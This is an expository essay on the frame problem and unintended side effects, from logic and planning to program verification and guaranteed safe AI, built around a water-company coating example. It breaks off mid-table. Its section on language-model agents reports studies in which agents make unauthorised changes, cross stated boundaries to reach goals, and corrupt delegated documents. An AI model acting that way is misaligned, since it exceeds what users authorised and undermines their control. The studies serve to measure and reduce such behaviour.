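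Language models learn both facts and some way of applying them from training on text. They do not store their knowledge as a list of sentences, so Shanahan's epistemological problem, as he words it, does not directly arise for them. People can test whether the models can pick out what is relevant.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked models to act as a city guide. The prompt lists ten facts, including that a car has broken down in the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, and the mimosa is in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model must say which facts affect the route. Oka then adds that there is construction on the way, that the path near the café is closed, and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards,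 so the late trains become relevant.

Oka ran the task five times on each of 13 models or model versions and scored each answer from 0 to 10 on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the new facts. Several of the commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistently scored high. Scores varied for the open models, all of which had fewer than four billion parameters. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities that the frame problem requires.

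The study is small, and the same person devised the task and the criteria. Its design also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the prompt puts every relevant fact on a list of ten, whereas Dennett's robots had no such list. A harder test would leave the unstable building out of the prompt and check whether the model's response included a question about the route's safety.

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to the original logical problem. It took eight domains from planning competitions, such as stacking blocks and driving trucks between depots, and translated their rules into English. Each question gives the model the rules, a starting situation and a series of 1, 10 or 19 actions. The correct answers come from a logic program, so the researchers know exactly what each action changes. Of the 3,498 test questions, 2,195 are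 true-or-false, and a model could get about half of those right by guessing.

| Kind of question | What the model has to work out | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| fluent tracking | the properties of one object after the actions | 73.6 |
| state tracking | all the properties of the situation after the actions | 65.6 |
| effects of actions | what is true after one further action | 62.4 |
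| action executability | which actions are possible, or which is the first impossible one | 58.7 |
| composite | a combination of up to three of the other kinds | 51.2 |
| numerical | a number, such as how many actions are possible | 33.2 |

The two tracking tasks test non-effects as well as effects, since the model has to carry forward every property that no action has changed. The models evidently did this often, but far from always.

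The researchers also added indirect effects. In the blocks domain, for example, a block is *clear* if nothing is on top of it, and *stable* if it is clear and on the table. Putting a second block on top of a stable one therefore makes the lower block neither clear nor stable, although the description of the action mentions neither property. Some of these chains of dependence are four levels deep. GPT-4o got none of the questions with indirect effects right. Because of its cost, the researchers tested o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained for longer reasoning, only on these questions. It scored 18.4 per cent.

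These models behaved rather like R1, which did not infer that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. They did not waste time on irrelevant implications, but they missed indirect effects that mattered. However, all of them date from 2024, and several generations of stronger models have followed. The model with more training in reasoning did better even then, so newer ones can probably derive many more indirect effects, and 18.4 per cent should not be taken as a limit.

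For the water company, it matters more that a logic program produced all the correct answers. The questions in ActionReasoningBench include every rule needed, so they test whether a model can derive consequences. A company with a formal world model can leave that to a prover, which already does it reliably. The company needs help deciding what should be in the world model, which ActionReasoningBench does not test.

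*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that learned models have a "prediction frame problem" of their own. It says that they work in well-defined, static settings, are limited to their training data, and cannot keep learning from new experience, because their design fixes which symbols they can process. Part of this seems too strong. In a second task, Oka told the models about an imaginary object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light, and several of them gave consistently good answers to questions about it. So a model can use a new concept if somebody explains it in the prompt. But the argument does apply to facts that are in neither the training data nor the prompt, such as what a coating that an AI system has just invented does to water.

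A model that always picked out the relevant facts would count against Fodor's conclusion by showing that a machine can do this, but it would leave open the philosophical question of how. Dennett complained about philosophers who explain how a magician saws a lady in half by saying that he only makes it appear so. Saying that a network has learned what is relevant is much the same kind of explanation. Without a better one, it is hard to predict on which questions a model will leave out something relevant, so even an engineer who only wants the model to work has a reason to look for one.

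### A good list and a complete list

Suppose the water company's engineers describe the coating to a language model and ask what could go wrong. The model may well mention bacteria, because people have written a lot about bacteria in water pipes. The engineers can then add the missing fluent, set a limit on it in the specification, and ask a microbiologist what makes bacteria grow. These steps alone could prevent the failure in the original story.

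Dennett describes planning failures of this sort. People plan how to get a piano upstairs, and may even walk the route beforehand, but then run into an obstacle that was "perfectly foreseeable but unforeseen". They had the knowledge but did not think of it in time. A language model should be good at finding such oversights because it is inexpensive to consult and its training covers more fields than any one engineer has studied.

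Say that the model returns forty possible harms. To treat the list as complete, the company would have to accept this statement:

For every harm h, if lining a pipe with this coating can cause h, then h is on the list.

Each good suggestion shows that one particular harm belongs on the list, but gives no reason to think there isn't a forty-first. If h stands only for changes in the fifty fluents of the world model, a program can check all fifty. But if h stands for anything that could hurt the people who drink the water, there is no such set to check. The company is then like Shanahan's robot, which cannot tell whether it has revised all its beliefs.

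The engineers could keep prompting the model until its answers contain nothing new, which would show that they had seen most of what it tends to output about coatings. Or they could compare two independent lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two reviewers each find 20 harms, and 16 are on both lists. The second reviewer found four-fifths of the first reviewer's harms. If the second reviewer also found four-fifths of *all* the harms, there are 25 in total. The two lists together contain 24, so about one is missing.

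This calculation is useful, but it assumes that a harm on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That assumption will probably be false for two language models trained on much the same texts. Both will list the harms that people often write about and miss those that nobody has described. If they listed the same 20 harms, the estimate would be that none was missing, even if the coating released a toxic compound that no chemist had studied.

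Asking the model for a longer list creates a different problem. If it names four hundred harms, the engineers cannot easily put them all into the specification, since each one needs a fluent, a limit and rules about what causes it. If they study every harm in full before deciding which to leave out, they are doing what R2D1 did. They could have the model rank the harms, but then the company relies on the model's ranking to decide which harms to ignore. The right ranking also depends on where the pipe is. A few bacteria that most people would never notice could be dangerous if the pipe supplies a hospital.

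An argument that a list is complete must explain why nothing outside the list can happen. The developers of seL4 can explain this for the kernel's code because their prover can find every function the kernel calls. A language model might propose a similar argument about a coating, and the engineers could then check its premises and steps rather than only the items on a list.

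## Side effects in planning: from unchanged facts to forbidden changes

The frame axiom for flushing a pipe is a prediction that flushing will leave the coating unchanged. An engineer can also turn it into an instruction to flush the pipe without changing the coating. McCarthy, Hayes and Reiter were concerned with the prediction, but the instruction became important in planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to search for a series of actions that reaches a goal.

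Planners already had a simple way to predict what stays the same. In the widely used STRIPS format, a state is the set of fluents that are true. Each action a has a list of fluents it makes true, Add(a), and a list of fluents it makes false, Del(a). Carrying out a in state s gives

(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Applying action a in state s removes the fluents in Del(a) and adds those in Add(a). Fluents on neither list stay as they were. The goal is a set of fluents that must be true at the end, and any plan that makes them true is correct, whatever else it changes.

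### Constraints on a planner

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples of correct plans that nobody would want. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A *softbot*, or software robot, gets a disk below 90 per cent full by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. To prevent such plans, Weld and Etzioni let people give a planner two kinds of constraint along with its goal.

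The constraint *dont-disturb(C)* forbids the agent to make statement C false at any point. Let W₀ describe the situation before the plan starts, and Wⱼ the situation after its j-th action. A plan with n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every way of filling in the variables in C,

if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C

where ⊨ means "implies". The agent must avoid new violations but need not repair old ones. For example, if C requires that nobody else can read a person's files, and one file is readable from the start, the agent may leave that file alone. Such constraints can never conflict with each other, because a plan that does nothing satisfies them all.

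A person can therefore impose both dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P), which together forbid any change in P. These constraints correspond to Soutchanski's pair of frame axioms for each action and true-or-false fluent, but they reject any plan that would change P, whereas the axioms state that an action does not change it.

The other constraint, *restore(C)*, lets C become false during the plan. It must be true again at the end, unless the goal G requires it to be false:

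if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wₙ ⊨ C or G ⊨ ¬C

Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal, so the softbot must refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting protected documents. Restore suits tasks such as closing drawers and hanging up phones. They rank it below the goal, so the softbot may leave a file uncompressed if it cannot otherwise carry out an order.

Suppose a user orders the softbot to free disk space and also gives it this constraint:

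dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Anything that starts out as a file must then remain a file or be on tape. The planner considers deleting paper.tex. It compares each effect of the deletion with the constraint and finds that the deletion would break it unless paper.tex is on tape. The planner has four possible responses:

| Response | What the planner does | For deleting paper.tex |
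|---|---|---|
| disavow | keeps the action, because its effect was already true at the start | fails, because the file exists |
| confront | prevents the condition under which the action has this effect | fails, because the deletion has no such condition |
| evade | makes another part of the constraint true | works, if the softbot copies the file to tape |
| refuse | drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal | works, if there is another way to free space |

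If it chooses to evade, the finished plan copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it.

The planner deals with restore constraints after it has planned how to achieve the goal. If the goal is to print a compressed file, it first plans to uncompress and print the file, and then adds a step to compress it again. This can fail if the first phase chose an action with side effects that no later step can undo, even though another action would have had no such effects. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they tried, probably because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

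These checks take little computation because the planner only compares lists of effects with constraints. Weld and Etzioni also considered having the agent prove in a general logic that each action was harmless, but rejected this as computationally intractable. Proof certificates revive that idea and leave the computationally demanding search for a proof to the AI system that produces the design.

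The method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, is the only cause of change, and can fully predict the effects of its actions. Weld and Etzioni also avoid the ramification problem by banning general rules about how facts depend on each other, so whoever describes an action has to list every fluent it changes. If deleting paper.tex breaks a program that reads it, but nobody listed that effect, the planner will find no conflict with a constraint that protects the program. Somebody also has to think of the constraint, and this softbot protects documents only because a user mentioned files and tape.

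### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known statement of the problem, centres on the difficulty of thinking of every constraint. It describes a robot whose designer rewards it only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls. There may be too many such side effects to identify and penalise one by one. Amodei and colleagues explain that an objective that mentions only one aspect of the surroundings implicitly treats the others as unimportant, so a robot may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage.

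In a footnote, they call this intuitively related to the frame problem. In both cases, the aim is to cover many facts with one short statement. But solving the frame problem would not protect the vase. A robot with perfect predictions would foresee that the vase will break and still break it, because its objective does not penalize breaking it.

Amodei and colleagues argue that a general rule against side effects makes sense because an agent's surroundings may already reflect what people want, so disruptions are bad on average. That is plausible for a furnished room, which people have arranged to suit themselves. Many researchers have tried numerical penalties on an agent's total impact. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), most of these penalties compare the outcome with what would happen if the agent did nothing.

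### When the model has no word for the harm

Sheila McIlraith, Reiter's former doctoral student, showed how to compile indirect effects into successor state axioms. She and her colleagues later brought the vase problem back to planning. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect of a plan as any change in the real world that carrying out the plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The definition includes harmless and welcome changes. It refers to the real world because a plan can have side effects that the planner's model does not predict.

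In the past, people usually wrote a planner's model and its goal together, so they knew what the model contained. If a program learns the model from data, the person who sets the goal may know much less about it. Klassen and colleagues describe six situations in which somebody might then leave something out of the goal. The water company could face all of them if it bought its world model from another firm:

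| Situation | Example for the coating | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't realise that the side effect is possible. | The model implies that bacteria will grow, but no engineer has thought of it. | reading a list of everything the model predicts will change |
| The person misunderstands what a fluent refers to. | The engineers think "disinfectant" means the level at the tap, but it means the level at the treatment works. | trying the model on cases with known answers |
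| The person doesn't know that the fluent exists. | The model has a fluent for bacteria, but the engineers have not found it. | reading the vocabulary |
| The model has no fluent for the side effect. | Nothing in the model refers to bacteria. | extending the model |
| The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible. | The model includes bacteria, but no rule by which the coating makes them grow. | testing a pipe |
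| The person expects the system to use common sense. | The engineers assume that the system will avoid anything that makes people ill. | asking the system how it interpreted the request |

A missing fluent is a different problem because writing the goal more carefully may not help. Suppose two pipes are identical except that one has bacteria on its wall. A model with no fluent for bacteria represents both pipes by the same state, so any goal, constraint or penalty written in the model's vocabulary must treat them alike, even if the engineer who writes it knows all about bacteria.

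Klassen and colleagues add that nobody can exclude such an effect, "at least not in a direct way", but there are indirect ways. If the model has a fluent for disinfectant, an engineer can require enough of it to keep bacteria down. They also mention an older method in which the planner produces several different plans and the user picks one. A microbiologist might reject one of five recipes because bacteria can feed on an ingredient, even though the model has no fluent for bacteria. Both methods depend on somebody who knows about the harm and has time to look for it.

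Learned models could also make the problem less common. A general-purpose model might have a vocabulary large enough to include vases and bacteria, even if the person setting the goal never thinks of them. A planner could then find side effects nobody had asked about, but it would need a way to decide which ones matter.

### A truck, a beaver and a raccoon

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, a companion paper by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues from the same year, compared three ways for a planner to decide. In its "Canadian wildlife" example, a robot truck has to cross a grid to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil onto every cell it enters, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells on its way. If it drives straight to the factory, the oil blocks all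 three of the animals' goals.

The planner can look for a plan that reaches the factory and minimises one of these numbers:

- the fluents that change without the goal requiring it;
- the planned routes of other agents that no longer work;
- the goals that other agents can no longer reach by any route.

Klassen and colleagues turn each of these into an ordinary planning problem with costs. For the first, once the truck has reached the factory, the planner must also record whether each remaining fluent has changed. Recording a change has a cost of one and recording no change has a cost of zero, so the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest changes.

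They tested twelve problems, most of them adapted from planning competitions. Three of the results show that fewer changes need not mean less harm:

| Problem | Unrequested changes: ordinary plan | Unrequested changes: plan with fewest changes | Goals blocked: ordinary plan | Goals blocked: plan with fewest changes | Goals blocked: plan that protects goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
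| floor tiles | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| storage | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the wildlife problem, the plan with the fewest changes left less oil but still blocked all three animal goals. In the floor-tile problem, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that was still achievable after the ordinary plan. Counting changes gives every fluent the same weight, although one oily cell on the only path to the fountain may matter more than four that are in nobody's way.

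Computing an ordinary plan took about half a second, while computing one that protected other agents' goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, even in these small problems. Klassen and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept and warn that the number of side effects depends heavily on the details of each problem.

The planner could protect these goals because the researchers had listed them by hand. They warn that a robot that protects listed goals might disrupt unlisted ones more. Still, people may find it easier to list what they want to do than everything that could go wrong. The water company could list drinking, cooking, washing and kidney dialysis fairly quickly. But if the world model has no fluent for bacteria, a program will conclude that people can still drink the water.

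Researchers can also overlook whole kinds of change. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, points out that work on side effects had concentrated on physical ones, such as a broken vase. The paper introduces epistemic side effects, which are unintended changes to what people know or believe. For instance, a robot that tidies a room may leave the room's owner unable to find things.

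### Side effects of incomplete models

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) start from the gaps in an agent's model. They argue that nobody can describe the open world perfectly, and list the qualification and ramification problems among the practical obstacles. For example, a self-driving car may obey every traffic rule and still drive through a puddle and soak pedestrians, because its model does not include people's dislike of being splashed.

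Such effects can occur even when the goal is right. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. The developers wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward to startle the birds. The developers later added this knowledge.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify harmful side effects by seven properties, which also apply to bacteria on the new coating:

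| Property | Possible values | Bacteria on the coating |
|---|---|---|
| severity | mild to safety-critical | depends on who drinks the water |
| reversibility | reversible or irreversible | a crew can strip the lining, but this does not undo an illness |
| avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | avoidable if a safer coating also stops corrosion |
| frequency | common or rare | perhaps rare overall but common where water stands still |
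| stochasticity | certain or a matter of chance | a matter of chance |
| observability | full, partial or none | none, unless somebody samples the pipe |
| exclusivity | prevents the task or does not | does not prevent the task, since the coating still stops corrosion |

The last two together make these bacteria hard to discover. People soon notice a side effect that stops the coating from working, but here the coating works and nobody sees the bacteria. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that seeing a change is different from recognising it as harmful. A robot may have a camera image of the scratch it made on a wall but no information that people mind scratches.

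They also review methods for avoiding side effects and note that these generally target effects that are significant but not safety-critical. Designers usually deal with safety-critical effects by redesigning the system and thoroughly retesting it. Several methods also rely on an accurate description of the state.

### Asking people which changes are acceptable

In one of the methods they review, the agent asks the user for permission. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the features of the agent's surroundings into *free* ones, which the agent may change, *locked* ones, which it may not, and *unknown* ones. The agent treats an unknown feature as locked until the user permits a change. This is a closed-world assumption about permission, since whatever the user has not allowed is forbidden.

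In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would make dirty. Other routes require the robot to move a box or open a door. The user may not mind any of this, but the robot does not know that, and asking about every object in the building would be tedious.

The robot first works out which questions could affect its plan. It plans as though every unknown feature were free, and finds that the best plan would dirty the carpet. It then plans as though the carpet were locked, and finds that the best plan would now move a certain box and open a certain door. It continues in this way and ends up with four relevant features: the carpet, two boxes and one door. It never needs to ask about a third box or another door, because no best plan changes them, whatever the user answers.

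If the robot may ask about only a few of these at once, it chooses the set of questions that minimizes the most it could lose by not having asked a different set. In 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets, Zhang and colleagues' method always found a set of questions as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and took less time. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with robots that start without any safe plan and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

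This could help the water company in some cases. If the world model includes the rule that the coating uses up disinfectant, the program would prompt the user to say whether the coating may lower the disinfectant level. An engineer might then remember what the disinfectant is for. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of the world and is uncertain only about what the user will accept. If nobody has written the rule about disinfectant, the program won't produce that prompt.

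### What language-model agents change without being asked

Agents built on language models now send email and edit code, and researchers have begun to count their unrequested changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified the set A of changes that the user had authorised, including some routine bookkeeping. If the agent makes the set of changes W, its side effects are

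W \ A

which are the changes in W that are not in A. In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a customer's email about an outage. An agent that also comments on a linked internal ticket has caused a side effect.

Eleven models attempted each task once. An unauthorised change occurred in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the goal. The second figure includes runs on 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question. In those tasks, any change counted as unauthorised and the goal could be empty. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does what the user clearly asked but also changes something it shouldn't.

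The rates for individual models across all tasks ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most tasks. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when tasks involved linked records, such as a series of meetings or a ticket connected to an email.

Coding agents also do more than people ask. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of runs on file-management tasks and created unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79 per cent of runs. These are the highest rates, not averages, and an extra test script may do no harm.

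*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) covers about 7,500 runs on 500 harmless tasks and observes that users rarely list which actions are off-limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, highlights the study's finding that removing an explicit statement of scope from the instructions raised the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. The review suggests that the agent was responding to the sentence about scope instead of inferring the limits from the task. Another explanation is that the sentence gave the agent information it could not have worked out. Under either explanation, the agent took far fewer unrequested actions when the limit was written down, which supports writing down the limits people do know.

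Agents do not always respect a written limit, however. In *ScopeBench* (2026), models crossed a stated boundary in an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of runs where that was the only way to reach the goal. Weld and Etzioni's planner would have rejected any plan that crossed the boundary.

Language models can also change things that nobody wants changed. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the strongest models had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the documents' content after 20 interactions. A STRIPS planner cannot make this kind of mistake within its own model, because anything not on an action's add or delete list stays the same.

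Other evidence suggests that unrequested changes can be rare. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports tests on business software in which the agent only had to look something up, so any change was unrequested. One type of agent made such changes in 9 of 465 tasks and another in 2 of 466. The agents had little reason to change anything in these tasks, and the researchers expect side effects to matter more in harder tasks.

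All of these counts depend on what the researchers can observe. *Overeager Coding Agents* requires a log of every channel that a forbidden action could use, because the test cannot count unlogged actions. Researchers can make such a log for office software because all the records are in a few databases, but nobody has a complete log of what happens inside a water pipe.

### Designs have their effects later

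An AI system that designs a coating could pass every test for unrequested actions, because it returns a recipe and a proof and changes no files, tickets or pipes. Amodei and colleagues write that systems that only make recommendations can typically do only limited harm, whereas people may be unable to correct a system that controls something directly. But that limit depends on people being able to judge the recommendation. The water company asks for a proof because its engineers cannot tell from the recipe whether the coating is safe.

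Weld and Etzioni's planner checks a fixed series of its own actions, on the assumption that the agent is the only cause of change. That assumption is false for the coating, because the AI system's work ends before anyone lines a pipe, and what follows depends on other people. Crews may line pipes badly, the treatment works may change its disinfectant, and families may go away for the summer and leave water standing in the pipes. The proof therefore has to cover every series of such actions that the world model allows, over the life of the coating.

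The coating also lacks the planner's ways of repairing or avoiding damage. A softbot can compress a file again after printing it, and a robot can ask about a carpet before stepping on it. With the coating, the engineers have to ask their questions while choosing a recipe, and the company has to arrange for someone to inspect the pipes and strip the lining if necessary.

The wildlife example comes closest to this situation, because the animals act after the truck has finished. But Klassen and colleagues consider only what other agents can do immediately afterwards, and acknowledge that this is short-sighted. The day after the lining, people can drink the water safely, but the bacteria may appear a month later. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention delayed effects of decision-support systems, including effects on health, as a subject for future research.

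The delay also gives the company a chance to test the recipe. An agent that deletes a file does the damage immediately, whereas a recipe harms nobody until people use it. The company can line one disused pipe, run water through it and take samples before lining any others. The trial would have to last long enough for bacteria to grow, and somebody would have to test the samples for them.

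## Specifications that list what may change

A harm specification lists the effects that a design must not have and allows everything else. A specification could instead list the changes that a design may cause and forbid all others. If the water company forgets to forbid bacteria in a harm specification, a dangerous coating passes. With a list of permitted changes, forgetting to permit a harmless change in the colour of the pipe wall would make a good coating fail, and an engineer would probably find out why. Programmers have written permission lists for decades, and verification tools check them routinely.

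### "And nothing else" in programs

A programmer usually specifies a procedure, which is a named piece of a program that other parts can call, with two conditions. The *precondition* must be true before the procedure runs, and the procedure must make the *postcondition* true. Suppose the water company has a procedure pay(c, amount) that records a payment by customer c. Its postcondition is

balance(c) after = balance(c) before − amount

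A procedure that also deletes the customer's address, or sets every other customer's balance to zero, meets this condition. To rule that out, the author has to add that c's address and meter reading, and every other customer's record, stay the same. These statements are frame axioms, and each procedure needs its own.

In *"And nothing else"* (1993), published two years after Reiter's solution to the logical frame problem, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter gave examples in which such specifications become long, cumbersome and hard to change. They blamed the lack of any way to state that a procedure changes nothing else. The problem is worst in object-oriented programs, where one kind of record can inherit the fields and procedures of another. If the company adds business customers, who have everything ordinary customers have plus a tax number, every inherited procedure needs a new clause about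 tax numbers.

A longer article, *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (1995), adapted the explanation closure axioms that Reiter had used. One such axiom might be that if a customer's balance has changed, somebody called either `pay` or the procedure that sends bills. Writing these axioms can also remind specification writers of something they left out of a procedure's specification.

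Many current tools attach the list to the procedure instead. For OpenJML, a tool that checks programs in the language Java, the programmer writes an *assignable* clause, which other languages call a "modifies" clause:

requires amount > 0  
assignable c.balance  
ensures c.balance == \old(c.balance) - amount

The top line is the precondition and the bottom line is the postcondition, where \old(…) means the value before the call. The middle line, the frame condition, lets the procedure change one field of one record. For a procedure that has no effect except to return a value, the programmer writes "assignable \nothing".

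The frame condition is an instruction to the person who writes `pay`, and the tool rejects the procedure if it assigns a value to any existing field that the condition doesn't list. Because the tool enforces this instruction, the person who calls `pay` can treat the condition as a reliable prediction. For example, the tool can conclude that the customer's address is the same after the call, without an axiom about addresses.

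A permission list can easily be too short. Suppose another rule requires a field called `total` to equal the sum of all the balances. Then `pay` has to change `total` as well, but its frame condition does not permit that, so no procedure can satisfy both. This is the ramification problem again. Or the program may compute balances from a list of payments instead of storing them, in which case permission to change the balance has to extend to that list. In both cases the programmer learns of the mistake, because a correct procedure fails the check.

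A program can also have two names for the same record. If c and d refer to one customer, changing c.balance also changes d.balance, although the frame condition does not mention d. Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem*, still counted framing among the most vexing open problems in program verification, particularly for object-oriented programs. His method infers what a procedure may change from its postcondition, so programmers don't have to write frame conditions. It then computes what the procedure does change, using an earlier method for finding which names can refer to the same thing.

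### The frame rule

*Separation logic*, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, handles shared names by describing memory in separate pieces. Its basic statements have the form

{P} C {Q}

which means that if P is true before command C runs, then C causes no memory error, and if C finishes, Q is true afterwards.

Write x ↦ 1 for a piece of memory that consists of exactly one cell, at address x, containing the number 1. The command [x] := 5 stores 5 in that cell, so

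{x ↦ 1} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5}

Now suppose the memory contains other cells. We would like to conclude that they stay the same, but we can't if we join the descriptions of the cells with an ordinary "and". The statement "the cell at x contains 1 and the cell at y contains 1" can be true when x and y are the same address, and then storing 5 at x also changes the cell at y.

Separation logic therefore adds a stronger connective. P * R means that the memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, and that P describes one part and R the other. The *frame rule* is

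if {P} C {Q}, then {P * R} C {Q * R}

provided that C does not assign a new value to any variable that R mentions. Take a second cell, at address y, that contains 2. The rule gives

{x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 2} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 2}

The proof about one cell now covers two, without a frame axiom. The side condition holds because the command changes the contents of the cell at x but not the addresses that the variables x and y stand for. The command y := x would violate this condition. It changes no cell, but it makes y stand for the address of the cell that contains 1, so it would be wrong to conclude that the cell at y still contains 2.

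The rule works because, in this logic, a command causes a memory error if it touches an existing cell outside the piece of memory it was given. A proof of {P} C {Q} shows that C runs without error in the memory that P describes, so C cannot touch any other existing cell. In effect, P lists the cells that C may change. R can describe a million other cells, including the data of programs written after the proof.

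The water company would like this kind of guarantee, one that covers things its engineers never thought of. Programmers can have it because a program's memory is a closed world. Every cell has an address, different cells have different addresses, and the definition of the programming language specifies every effect of every command. Reiter's causal completeness assumption holds for a program's memory because people designed computers that way.

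### Neighbouring memory rows

Real memory chips only approximate this design. The main memory of most computers stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of capacitors many times a second. To read or write a row, the chip raises the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Doing this repeatedly makes charge leak faster from the rows on either side. If a capacitor there loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit changes, even though no command addressed that row.

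In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers. Manufacturers have since added countermeasures, but they have also packed the capacitors more densely, which makes them easier to disturb. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google tested 15 modules of DDR5, a current type of memory, from one manufacturer and produced errors in all of them. Both groups chose access patterns that would cause errors, so their figures show how widespread the weakness is, not how often it matters in ordinary use.

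Suppose the cells at x and y lie in adjacent rows of the memory chip. A program stores 5 at x hundreds of thousands of times between two refreshes, and each store reaches the chip. One bit of the cell at y may then flip, changing its value from 2 to 3. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion is false of this machine. The logic treats cells as separate if their addresses differ, but on the chip, repeated stores to one cell can change another that is physically close to it.

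Dalrymple and colleagues take such hardware effects as a reason to extend specifications down to the physical level, with physics-based proofs for sensors, memory devices and processors. Engineers could, for example, limit how often the chip may open any one row between refreshes. A low enough limit would make the frame rule accurate again for this effect, but engineers would know to set one only after someone had discovered that the number of accesses matters.

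### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for AI systems and their outputs to cover the physical world too. Their family of approaches, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components: a world model, a safety specification (a harm specification is one kind) and a verifier, which supplies the guarantee.

Besides a valid proof, their definition calls for a specification that expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. It also calls for a world model that covers all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overestimates them.

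They also grade possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the grades:

| Component | Low | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| world model | a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | models of cause and probability that human experts have fully audited | none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| safety specification | human judges rely on their intuitions | hand-written rules for a few properties | everything that people might want, in all contexts |
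| verifier | ad hoc tests | sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The water company's limits on corrosion and five metals belong in the middle of the second row. The highest grade of world model would not help the company, because nobody can prove a coating safe in every possible world when any substance is poisonous in some conceivable one. That grade suits statements about a program's inputs and outputs, such as the statement that an output list is in increasing order.

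Engineers can write a world model by hand, as they have for aircraft controllers. For more complex surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write it as a program, or that a learning system could infer many candidate theories from data and weigh them by probability. The most ambitious option is to derive the model from the laws of physics. They concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. People have to infer both these facts and which bacteria live in a town's water from observations, with a cautious allowance for what they don't know.

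### Overestimating on purpose

To overestimate an effect, engineers let the world model allow more than can really happen. Let *Real* be the set of all courses of events that could follow the lining of the pipes, and *Allowed* the set that the world model allows. If

Real ⊆ Allowed

If a model allows everything that could really happen, and the specification holds for everything the model allows, then the specification holds in reality. Such a model may still predict poorly.

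Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The model includes a set of things each person might do, and the verifier has to check that the specification holds for all of them. The water company can then allow for households that use water every hour and households that go away on holiday, without estimating how many of each there are.

Suppose the limit for lead is 10 micrograms per litre, and that lead passes from the coating into water that stands in the pipe. Chemists know the rate only roughly, so the engineers use the highest rate that fits the measurements. They also assume that the release never slows down. It would slow down eventually, but nobody has measured when. For three recipes the highest rates are 0.5, 4 and 6 micrograms per litre per day, and the model predicts these amounts of lead in a litre:

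| Longest time that water may stand in the model | Recipe A | Recipe B | Recipe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5, passes | 4, passes | 6, passes |
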